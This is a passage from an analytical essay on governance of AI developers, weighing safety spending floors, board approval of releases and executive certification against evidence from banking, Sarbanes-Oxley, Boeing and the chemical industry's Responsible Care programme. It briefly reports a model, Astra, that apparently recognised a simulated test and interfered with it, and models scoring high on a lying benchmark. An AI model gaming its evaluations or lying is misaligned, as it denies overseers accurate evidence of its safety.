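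Testing before a release is another good candidate for a minimum. A company could promise a minimum number of both person-weeks and calendar weeks of testing for each major model. With only a person-week minimum, it could supply forty person-weeks by assigning forty people for one week. A rule like this would have given GPT-4o's testers a commitment to cite when the launch date was already fixed.

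Automation makes simple headcounts less useful even for this work. Anthropic's automated system did in two days what had taken bounty hunters weeks or months, and a floor based on the number of human testers would not have counted its work. A minimum amount of testing, such as the number of attack methods tried on each release, would remain more useful as testing is automated. For open-ended research, compute may be the better unit, since both human and AI researchers need it.

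### Objections to floors

The easiest way to get around a safety minimum is to relabel other work as safety. A company that spends 5% of its compute on safety can report 20% by reclassifying work that uses another 15%. It may not need to be dishonest, because many techniques serve both safety and commercial purposes. Training models on human feedback, for example, makes them less likely to give dangerous answers and also makes them pleasant enough to sell. Altman widened OpenAI's category in this way when he changed it from superintelligence alignment to safety across the whole company.

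A staffing quota may also lower the quality of hires, since managers who must fill fifty safety posts by December may take whoever is available. California's nurse-to-patient mandate created the same risk, because it let hospitals meet part of the requirement with less qualified nurses. But *Contradicting Fears, California's Nurse-to-Patient Mandate Did Not Reduce the Skill Level of the Nursing Workforce in Hospitals* (McHugh, Kelly, Sloane and colleagues, 2011) found that skill levels did not fall. This is only partly reassuring for AI companies, because their hires, unlike nurses, don't have to meet a minimum standard set by a licensing exam.

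A minimum can also become a maximum in practice. Once a company has promised 10%, a manager who wants 12% may have to explain why the official figure is not enough. In California, hospital staffing rose overall compared with other states, so any hospitals that cut back to the legal minimum did not cancel out the gains at others. The risk is greater for an AI company that sets its minimum well below current spending, because it could make large cuts and still advertise that it had kept its promise.

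A floor on safety resources cannot guarantee progress, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, and doubling a budget does not double the number of good ideas. But researchers still need enough resources to test the ideas they already have. According to the account Kahn heard, Superalignment's researchers had ideas they could not test for lack of compute.

Supporters of minimums can reply that inputs are at least easier to verify than outcomes. An auditor can check payroll records and computing cluster logs, whereas informed people can disagree about whether "the risk is acceptably low". But these records are better evidence of how much was used than of what it was used for. An auditor could confirm from the logs that a project used 10,000 chips for a week and still not know whether it was safety research.

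A company could narrow that gap by publishing its definition before the period begins and having someone outside research management classify doubtful projects. It could also report separate totals for work that only improves safety and work that also improves products. If OpenAI had done this in July 2023, a later change from one category to the other would have appeared in the figures.

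## What board oversight and personal certification have achieved in other industries

Nobody has measured whether board sign-off makes AI releases safer, because few developers have tried anything like it and none has done so for long. Other industries have used similar rules for years. American banks have chief risk officers and board risk committees, heads of listed companies certify their accounts, and British bank executives are accountable for specific parts of the business. Boeing set up a board committee on aircraft safety after two fatal crashes. Banks offer the best statistics because there are many of them and they publish detailed figures every year.

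### Risk managers at American banks

Banks make money by taking risks, so their risk managers' main job is to prevent rare, very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks with more powerful risk managers were less exposed to such losses. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

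The researchers used company filings for 1994 to 2009 to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. Four of its six components concern the chief risk officer (CRO), who is responsible for risk across the bank: whether the bank has a CRO, whether the CRO is an executive officer, whether the CRO is among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

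Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure, tail risk, is a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days, or about thirteen days a year. When they compared banks with one another, a rise of one standard deviation in the index (a typical gap between banks) went with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When they compared each bank with itself over time, tail risk was 13.2% lower. The average tail risk of 4.7% would therefore fall to about 4.4% on the first estimate or 4.1% on the second. Banks with a high index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

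Cautious banks may choose both safer business and stronger risk managers. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes any permanent difference in culture, but not a change in its attitude to risk that affects both at once. This concern is greater because banks that did worst in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. The link between strong risk management and smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities also disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the disproportionate holdings of the largest banks. After further tests, they concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole result.

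*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an exchange rate or whether a borrower defaults. Banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) made more use of the riskiest kinds, including credit derivatives, but not of older and safer kinds such as futures. According to the University of Toronto's account of the study, JPMorgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a CRO, and 2008. That example is weak evidence by itself, since the whole market for credit derivatives was growing very fast.

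Pernell and her colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that risk managers had lost influence in the booming 1990s and won it back by promising to increase profits for a given amount of risk, so they arrived as CROs already in favour of derivatives. The second is licensing, meaning that other managers felt less need to police themselves once a senior officer was visibly in charge of risk. AI staff who relax because they expect the board to catch their mistakes are reacting in the same way. The cause could also run the other way, because a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire a CRO first.

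The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Pernell and her colleagues compared banks that had a CRO with banks that did not. Under Ellul and Yerramilli's broader definition, every bank in their sample had a CRO by 2008. Around the crisis, their index therefore probably distinguished banks mostly by the officer's standing and the directors' experience and activity. Over the whole period, the CRO was an executive officer in only 40% of the yearly observations and among the five best-paid executives in 20%. In about 69%, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance. Many banks could therefore reassure their managers that somebody was watching risk without giving that person much power.

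Giving risk officers more authority is not enough, though. Pernell says that many banks gave their new CROs considerably more power, and the officers used it to promote derivatives. The two studies also look at different outcomes, and a bank can hold more derivatives yet lose less on its worst days if someone competent limits its positions. Ellul and Yerramilli also found stronger risk management at banks that traded more derivatives, but took this to mean that riskier businesses needed stronger controls.

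A safety officer's incentives at an AI company therefore matter as much as the title. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have some formal standing, but if their careers depend on helping launches go ahead, they are in much the same position as the risk managers who rebuilt their influence by promising profits.

### When Congress required risk committees

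After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and its regulations required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a separate board risk committee. The committee had to meet at least quarterly and have an independent chair and at least one member experienced in risk management. Companies with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Many banks already had both, so researchers could compare them with banks that acted only because the law required it.

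Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared 14 banks that had to add a risk committee with 38 that already had one. Their main measure, how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, fell in both groups after the law passed, but no faster in the banks with new committees. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it, which should otherwise be mostly alike, and again found no significant difference.

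Their result for CROs was worse. Risk at the banks that had to appoint one rose, relative to the others, by 23% of the median bank's risk. But only four banks had to appoint one, so one or two unusual cases could account for the rise. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), reports no evidence of a causal effect from either committees or CROs.

Fourteen banks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The law also introduced stress tests and other controls at the same time, which may have masked any effect of the committees. Still, the study is better evidence about a mandate than a comparison of banks that chose for themselves whether to have a committee. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) made a similar point with a single case, JPMorgan, which had a board risk committee and a chief risk officer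 when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy that year.

*Why do Bank Boards have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason a mandate might do so little. The directors of a simple lender can follow its risks through the ordinary accounts, which the audit committee already checks. A large bank that trades complex products needs specialised measures of risk and directors with the time and knowledge to question them. Such banks tended to set up risk committees before the law required it.

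In the final version of the study, published in 2026, Stulz and colleagues followed banks from 2003 to 2018. Banks that added a committee because the law required it became no safer, while those that had chosen to have one had lower tail risk afterwards but more volatile share prices overall. Banks whose voluntary committees had more members with expertise in risk or finance also had fewer bad loans and earned better returns for the risk they took. But large banks with a committee in 2006 did no better in the crisis than those without one, which is serious evidence against the idea that a committee protects a bank when it most needs it.

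Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees in 2017, 14 of them at banks. The chairs described regular direct contact with the CRO, which suggests that they did more than approve whatever the chief executive sent them. They estimated that their committees spent slightly more than half of their meeting time on regulatory matters. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, they rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at 1.7 on average. This could mean that the managers were good or that the directors rarely pushed back, and chairs are unlikely to say that their own committees simply approve what management proposes.

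*Risk governance*, a Cranfield University study of US banks, found more benefit from one specific board practice, setting a risk appetite (a written limit on how much risk of each kind the bank may take). Banks that adopted the practice performed better, and it was also strongly associated with tail risk. Again, better-run banks may have adopted it more readily. But directors are plausibly more useful when they set limits in advance than when they react to a proposal.

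An AI company's board could do the same by deciding before tests begin which results would stop a release. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at OpenAI did so for GPT-6.1 Astra. If Anthropic adopted the board sign-off that Williams and Freund proposed, it would do so by choice, like the banks with the better results. Those results may be due to the kind of company that makes such a choice, in which case the same promise would achieve less at a developer that made it only under pressure.

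### Executives who sign for the accounts

The American Sociological Association lists the Sarbanes-Oxley Act among the laws that led banks to appoint chief risk officers. Congress passed it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to make the accounts of listed companies more reliable. Two of its sections are the best-known attempt to make individuals vouch for what a company reports.

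Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certificate with each annual and quarterly report. They certify that:

- they have read the report, and as far as they know it contains no untrue or misleading statement about anything important;
- the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, the routine checks against error and fraud, and have evaluated whether these work;
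- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness in the controls and any fraud by managers.

Another section makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it is false, with a maximum of 20 years in prison for doing so wilfully.

Section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. In testimony to Congress, John Coates of Harvard Law School described the section as requiring "disclosures about financial controls" (Coates 2025). A company with poor controls can therefore comply by disclosing that they are poor.

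The effect of a signature is hard to separate from the effects of the Act's other provisions. The closest thing to a test came in the summer of 2002, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that investors barely reacted. Hirtle (2006) looked at 42 bank holding companies and found that their shares rose when executives certified. Banks' finances are particularly hard for investors to assess, so certification may have given them more information. Both studies measured what investors believed, so neither shows whether the accounts became more accurate.

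The criminal penalty proved difficult to use. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. All five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. Executives who certify only what they know have some reason to avoid learning about problems. The Act also requires them to evaluate the company's internal controls, partly to counter that incentive.

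The evidence on section 404 is more substantial. In the first year, about one in six of the larger companies it covered reported that their controls were ineffective, and the share fell below one in ten within a few years. Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, also fell. In a study of 10,479 restatements over a decade, reported in CPA Practice Advisor (2014), announcements peaked soon after section 404 took effect and later fell sharply, with 255 of the more serious kind in 2012. One would expect this pattern if companies first found old errors and then made fewer new ones. The article puts the fall in serious restatements at 86%, but it gives the same peak, 1,784, for serious restatements as for all restatements, so the real fall in serious ones may have been smaller.

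Companies still tend to discover weaknesses in their controls late. Rice and Weber (2012) examined companies that had to correct their accounts because of problems with their controls. Only a minority had reported those problems while the accounts were wrong. The others had assessed their controls as effective, which later proved mistaken. In critical testimony to Congress, Lawrence Cunningham (2025) said that a company with strong controls can still misstate its accounts, and that one with weak controls can report accurately.

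Complying with the Act cost far more than the SEC had expected. In 2003 the SEC estimated that management's part of section 404 would cost about $91,000 a year per company, excluding the auditor's work. An association of finance executives surveyed 217 mostly large companies about the first year and found an average total cost of more than $4 million. Williams and Freund's description of board sign-off and staffing minimums as "relatively low-cost" is a similar guess. Signing itself costs little, but the work a careful person would need done before signing may be expensive.

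Two studies used the lighter rules for small companies to weigh these costs against the benefits. Iliev (2010) compared companies on either side of the size limit for early compliance. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, as intended, but lost market value overall. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that small companies exempt from needing an auditor's opinion on their controls saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in later earnings because of problems that went unfixed. Both findings may be right, because Iliev studied the expensive early years, before regulators simplified the audit in 2007.

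*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In surveys, people with direct knowledge of financial reporting said that it had improved. The review found that the Act's costs were substantial, especially for smaller companies, but had fallen over time. It could not establish whether the Act had done more good than harm, mainly because so much else changed after 2002.

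An AI executive who signed a statement that a model's risks were acceptable would be certifying an opinion, which is difficult to prove false. Parts of section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would work better for AI companies. The chief executive and the head of safety could certify that staff had run every test the company reported, that the report left out no unfavourable result they knew of, and that they had told the board about each serious weakness in the safeguards. A signed statement to OpenAI's board in 2022 would have made clear what Altman was claiming about the approvals for GPT-4, and made a false claim much riskier for him.

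### Named managers in British finance

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by saying they did not know what was happening, or that a committee had decided. The Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, is meant to prevent this. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing who is responsible for what. Regulators must approve the most senior appointments in advance. When a firm breaks a rule, regulators can punish the manager responsible for that area if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

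One case is unusually similar to a model release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in a single weekend. The system failed, many customers lost access to their accounts, and the bank took until December to return to normal. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022 and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. Abarca was responsible for the bank's dealings with the company that built and ran the system, and had relied on the company's assurances that the system was ready without sufficiently checking them.

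A review by the law firm Slaughter and May had already criticised TSB's board, which approved the move, for failing to challenge the timetable properly. TSB had board approval, a named manager and a written assurance of readiness, but it still launched a system that did not work. The regime did not prevent the failure, but it allowed someone outside the bank to hold an individual responsible for his part in it.

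Evidence that the regime changed behaviour more widely comes mostly from the people it covers. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published an evaluation in which about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on how individuals behaved. Those firms were answering their own supervisor, which may have made them less critical. All banks came under the rules on the same day, so researchers have no unaffected British banks to compare them with. Regulators have fined few senior managers, which could mean that managers have become more careful or that cases are hard to prove.

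Some AI developers, including Anthropic and xAI, already name responsible people in their own policies. These employees normally answer only to their company, whereas British bankers answer to a regulator that must approve them and can fine them, even after they have left. A written division of responsibilities would still be useful at an AI company, because staff would know who has to be satisfied before a launch, and investigators would later know whom to ask.

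### A board's duty to have a system

American law also makes demands on directors. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts decide most of the important cases about directors' duties. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors of Delaware companies have had a duty to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if the directors set up no system for reporting problems, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Carelessness is not enough, so judges have dismissed most such claims early.

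In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court made clear that the duty covers safety. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream company, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had to recall all its products and stop production. A lower court had dismissed a shareholder's suit against the directors.

The Delaware Supreme Court revived a shareholder lawsuit against Blue Bell's directors over a listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no set times to discuss food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received several worrying reports in the years before the outbreak, but nothing in the minutes showed that they had told the board. Blue Bell's lawyers argued that the company had to follow food regulations and that inspectors visited its factories. The court replied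 that this was not a system for the board itself to monitor food safety, which it called "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream.

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately pleaded that the board had no system for overseeing aircraft safety. No committee had direct responsibility for it, the audit committee concentrated on financial risks, and the board did not discuss safety regularly. Managers reported to the directors when they chose to, and mostly about production and sales. The shareholders had also adequately pleaded that the directors ignored the warning from the first crash and treated the crash largely as a public relations problem.

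In both cases, the courts decided only whether the claim could go ahead, so they assumed the shareholders' account was true. Neither case reached a verdict on the directors' conduct. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

These cases set a low standard. A board meets it by making a genuine attempt to stay informed, even if it then makes a bad decision. Directors who regularly received safety reports, questioned them and kept minutes would probably meet it easily, even if they did not have to vote on releases. The cases are most relevant to developers whose frameworks give directors no part in decisions about severe risks. If safety is as central to an AI company as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell, its directors would be unwise to rely on a staff committee that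 never reports to them.

### Boeing's safety committee and the door plug

In August 2019, before the 2021 decision, Boeing's board had already set up what the court found missing, a permanent committee to oversee the safety of design, production and operation, called the Aerospace Safety Committee. Boeing also created a central safety organisation, gave engineers a reporting line outside the business units and later appointed a chief aerospace safety officer.

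On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 with 177 people on board, a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills a space where some airlines have an extra exit. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside it happened to be empty.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair damaged rivets next to it, and had closed it without putting the bolts back. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, which would have led to an inspection, but nobody made one. In 2025 the investigators concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. They also blamed the Federal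 Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, for ineffective enforcement, because earlier audits had found repeated problems with the same procedure.

In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had required after the crashes published a review of Boeing that it had begun before the accident. The panel drew on documents, staff surveys and more than 250 interviews, and found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Many employees did not understand the new safety procedures or how to report a concern, and some doubted they could report one without retaliation.

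One accident cannot show that Boeing's committee was useless, since it may have prevented others. But it had existed for more than four years without ensuring that a basic record-keeping rule worked on the factory floor. Directors depend on reports from below, and they received none about the removal, which nobody had recorded.

AI developers have made comparable mistakes, such as when Anthropic's staff accidentally gave models internet access during tests. A board that voted on every release would not have seen that error beforehand. Directors would have a better chance of catching such problems if someone regularly checked whether staff followed testing and access procedures, and reported failures to the board without going through the managers responsible.

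### Differences that limit the comparison

Banks, hospitals and aircraft makers can learn from frequent smaller failures. Loans go bad every month and mechanics report faults every day, so a risk committee can see whether things are getting worse long before a disaster. The boards of AI companies may get no such warning of the worst harms.

Suppose 2% of major AI releases led to a serious incident and board approval cut this to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 releases with board approval and 2,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. If developers made a total of 50 major releases a year, reaching those numbers would take more than 90 years. Evidence as good as that from the banking studies, which were inconclusive, is therefore unlikely to arrive in time to guide AI companies.

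The severity of the harm also changes what counts as success. The banks that Ellul and Yerramilli studied reduced their losses on bad days by a modest fraction, which is useful to a bank that will face many bad days and survive most of them. Reducing the chance of an irreversible catastrophe by the same fraction would also be valuable, but it could leave most of the danger in place. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded the aircraft, and engineers spent twenty months on repairs before it flew again in the United States. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model from use in the same way.

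AI company boards also have less time to review decisions. US banks' risk committees must meet at least once a quarter, and executives certify accounts on the same schedule. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks after its first warning about the model, so the entire decision could have fallen between two quarterly meetings. A board that wants to review releases has to meet when a model is ready or delay the release until its next meeting.

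Finally, auditors can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting standards that the company did not write, and aviation regulators have long-established requirements for a safe aircraft. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds and choose their own tests. A model can also interfere with its own test, as Astra did when it appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, a problem that auditors do not face when they examine a loan. Two conscientious directors could read the same file on such a model and disagree about whether to release it, with no agreed standard to show which of them was wrong.

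## How procedures become formalities, and when they do not

Boeing's safety committee met for more than four years without making sure that factory workers recorded their repairs. When American banks set up risk committees because Congress required them to, the banks became no safer. Since the 1970s, sociologists have tried to explain how an organisation can have a structure without the behaviour that normally justifies it.

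*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt many offices, policies and procedures because courts, professions and public opinion consider them proper, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation with the expected structure gains legitimacy, which brings it money and a better chance of survival. It can also point to that structure if someone accuses it of negligence.

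However, the expected structure often gets in the way of daily work. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations cope by decoupling the two, so that the structure stays in place while staff do what seems practical. Managers leave goals vague, delegate the work to professionals and avoid measuring results, and inspections become mostly ceremonial. In one of their examples, hospitals make it their goal to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

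A procedure can become a formality without anyone lying. People assume that their colleagues are competent and act in good faith, and checking their work closely would imply distrust. A director who asks the head of safety for the raw test logs may seem to be accusing someone, so reading the summary is more comfortable.

Meyer and Rowan expected formal procedures to be more decoupled from daily work where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but the output of schools and of research and development units is much harder to appraise. An AI developer's customers soon find out whether a model writes good code, but they cannot easily tell whether its release was acceptably safe. On this theory, a developer's safety procedures are more likely to be decoupled from its daily work than its procedures for making the model useful.

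Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, applied the idea to employment discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Edelman argued in the early 1990s that employers responded with symbolic compliance, setting up visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures that signalled compliance whether or not they changed who got hired. In later work on federal court decisions, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, which gave employers a part in deciding what the law meant.

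Kimberly Krawiec, a legal scholar, made a similar argument about corporate misconduct in a 2003 article on "cosmetic compliance". American law treats a company more leniently if it has a compliance programme, which might include a code of conduct, training and a hotline. A court can easily see whether a company has these things, but not whether they prevent wrongdoing, so a company can get lenient treatment for a programme that doesn't work. Krawiec expected this to lead to too little deterrence and a lot of expensive compliance programmes. A law that gave AI developers credit simply for holding a board vote would carry the same risk.

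### Signs of an empty review

A review can become empty in several ways, and most of them leave traces that someone with access to the records could find.

The reviewers may see only the evidence that management provides. Directors cannot object to a result that the summary leaves out. OpenAI's old board learned how little it knew about the Deployment Safety Board only when one director asked for the paperwork. An observer can check who wrote each document in the review file and whether any of those writers had no stake in the launch. It is a bad sign if a dozen difficult releases have produced no written disagreement.

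The file may also arrive too late to change anything. If a better filter takes a month to build and the directors get their papers two days before the launch, they can either approve the model as it is or cause a very public delay. An observer can check whether the reviewers received the file before the company first promised the model to customers, and whether they had enough time before the launch for the most likely fixes.

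In some companies nobody ever refuses a proposal, or nobody records the refusal. A long run of approvals can have an innocent explanation, discussed below, but minutes that contain only "approved" don't help anyone find out whether that explanation is right. Useful minutes would include the questions directors asked, the conditions they set and the proposals managers withdrew.

Reviewers may depend on the people they review. For example, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for a year at a time. Tracking what happened to reviewers who objected reveals more than an organisation chart showing who appoints whom. If those who recommended against a launch tend to be gone a year later, the remaining reviewers will notice and may be less willing to object.

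Exceptions can become routine too. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputed cases recorded by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

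OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was its first model rated High for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI answered that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous.

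Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. It released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google pointed to the ones for Gemini 3 Pro. It later said it had done further safety tests, but it did not publish them.

Gallagher is a critic of these companies, and any one of the explanations could be right. A rule for chatbots may make little sense for a coding tool. An observer should check whether the company wrote the exception down before it needed it, and compare how often the company has applied its rules with how often it has argued that they don't apply.

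### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Finally, a procedure can become a formality if it never starts because staff avoid concluding that a model has crossed the threshold that triggers it. Karnofsky described this pressure on staff under Anthropic's old policy, and the company gave it as one reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund note that such an incentive could lead to a misleading picture of the risk.

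The pressure can distort a result without anyone making an obviously unreasonable decision. Suppose a test can be run in three equally defensible ways, each of which wrongly clears a dangerous model 30% of the time. A team that runs all three and relies on the most reassuring result will clear the dangerous model about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) if the results are independent. In practice they would not be fully independent, so the figure would be lower, but still above 30%.

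An observer could look for definitions that change shortly before a model needs testing, tests that staff repeat only after bad results, and scores that cluster just on the safe side of a limit. After the coding model, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a MASK score of 49%, one point below its limit. A single score like that proves nothing. But if ten models scored within a point or two of a limit, at least nine would land on the safe side by chance only about 1% of the time, assuming each model was equally likely to land on either side.

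Companies sometimes declare a threshold crossed, or possibly crossed, even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic did so in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026. But neither faced the years of delay that worried Karnofsky, so these cases are reassuring mainly about thresholds with consequences a company can tolerate.

One advantage of procedural commitments is that staff have much less reason to avoid a threshold that triggers a board vote than one that triggers a pause. But this advantage shrinks as the board becomes more demanding. If directors often send models back for two months of work, product managers will again hope that the next model falls just below the threshold.

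### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tried something very close to the AI companies' voluntary frameworks. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

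*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as emergency planning and pollution, but did not set results that companies had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could meet it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each year members assessed their own progress and submitted the result with the chief executive's signature, and no outsider had to check it. One director of the trade association that ran the program called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association's board, which consisted of chemical executives, had never expelled a member for falling short.

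King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories have had to file since 1987. Their data ran up to 1996 and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far above or below that level each company's plants were.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Pollution from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept to about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention to the companies outside it.

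When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after the programme began, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, and more confident that it had not made them better.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies chose whether to join. One of their methods used the circumstances of a company's other plants. If local pressure in New Jersey pushes a company to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper. If it joins as a result, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated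 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by 4% a year, so this increase would cancel nearly four years of reductions.

The size of that estimate is uncertain. In an earlier working paper with a somewhat smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect in most of their tests and increases of 7% to 9% in a few, using pollution per employee. Their method also assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up the next. But membership did not reduce pollution on average in either version.

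The programme may have done better on accidents. Before 2002, they seem to have been rarer at members' plants than at similar plants outside the programme, though estimates of the difference vary widely. This would make sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

#### After outside certification

The association changed the programme after the criticism. In 2002 its vice president, Terry Yosie, told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 members also needed an outside body to certify that they met the programme's requirements. King was hopeful about such checks, arguing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*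 that effective programmes need outside pressure and impartial evaluation, and that more successful ones often use third parties.

Certification by itself seems to have achieved little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, and the accident record may have left less room for improvement. A simpler explanation is that a certifier can confirm that a plant has a system for managing pollution without confirming that the system makes the plant cleaner.

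The industry's own figures are more favorable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall in the more serious class of process safety events since 2017. That fall compares Responsible Care's members with their own past, not with non-members. In the 1990s, members were also getting cleaner, but non-members were improving faster.

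An AI safety framework resembles the early version of Responsible Care because the company chooses its own goals, reports its own progress and faces few penalties from other developers. Anthropic's yearly outside review of its procedures is closer to the version after 2005. The evidence from the chemical industry gives little reason to expect either arrangement to achieve much where safety conflicts with profit, although that industry's experience with pollution cannot settle what will happen in AI.

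### When planning worked

*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash 2006) puts Responsible Care in the same category as certain legal duties to plan. Both are meant to change how managers run a plant without prescribing a technology or a level of performance. If such rules always turned into paperwork, the legal duties should have failed too.

Mandatory planning does not always become a formality. During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants across the country to compare those under the new rules with the rest. Plants that had to plan made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to reduce pollution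 at its source by producing less waste.

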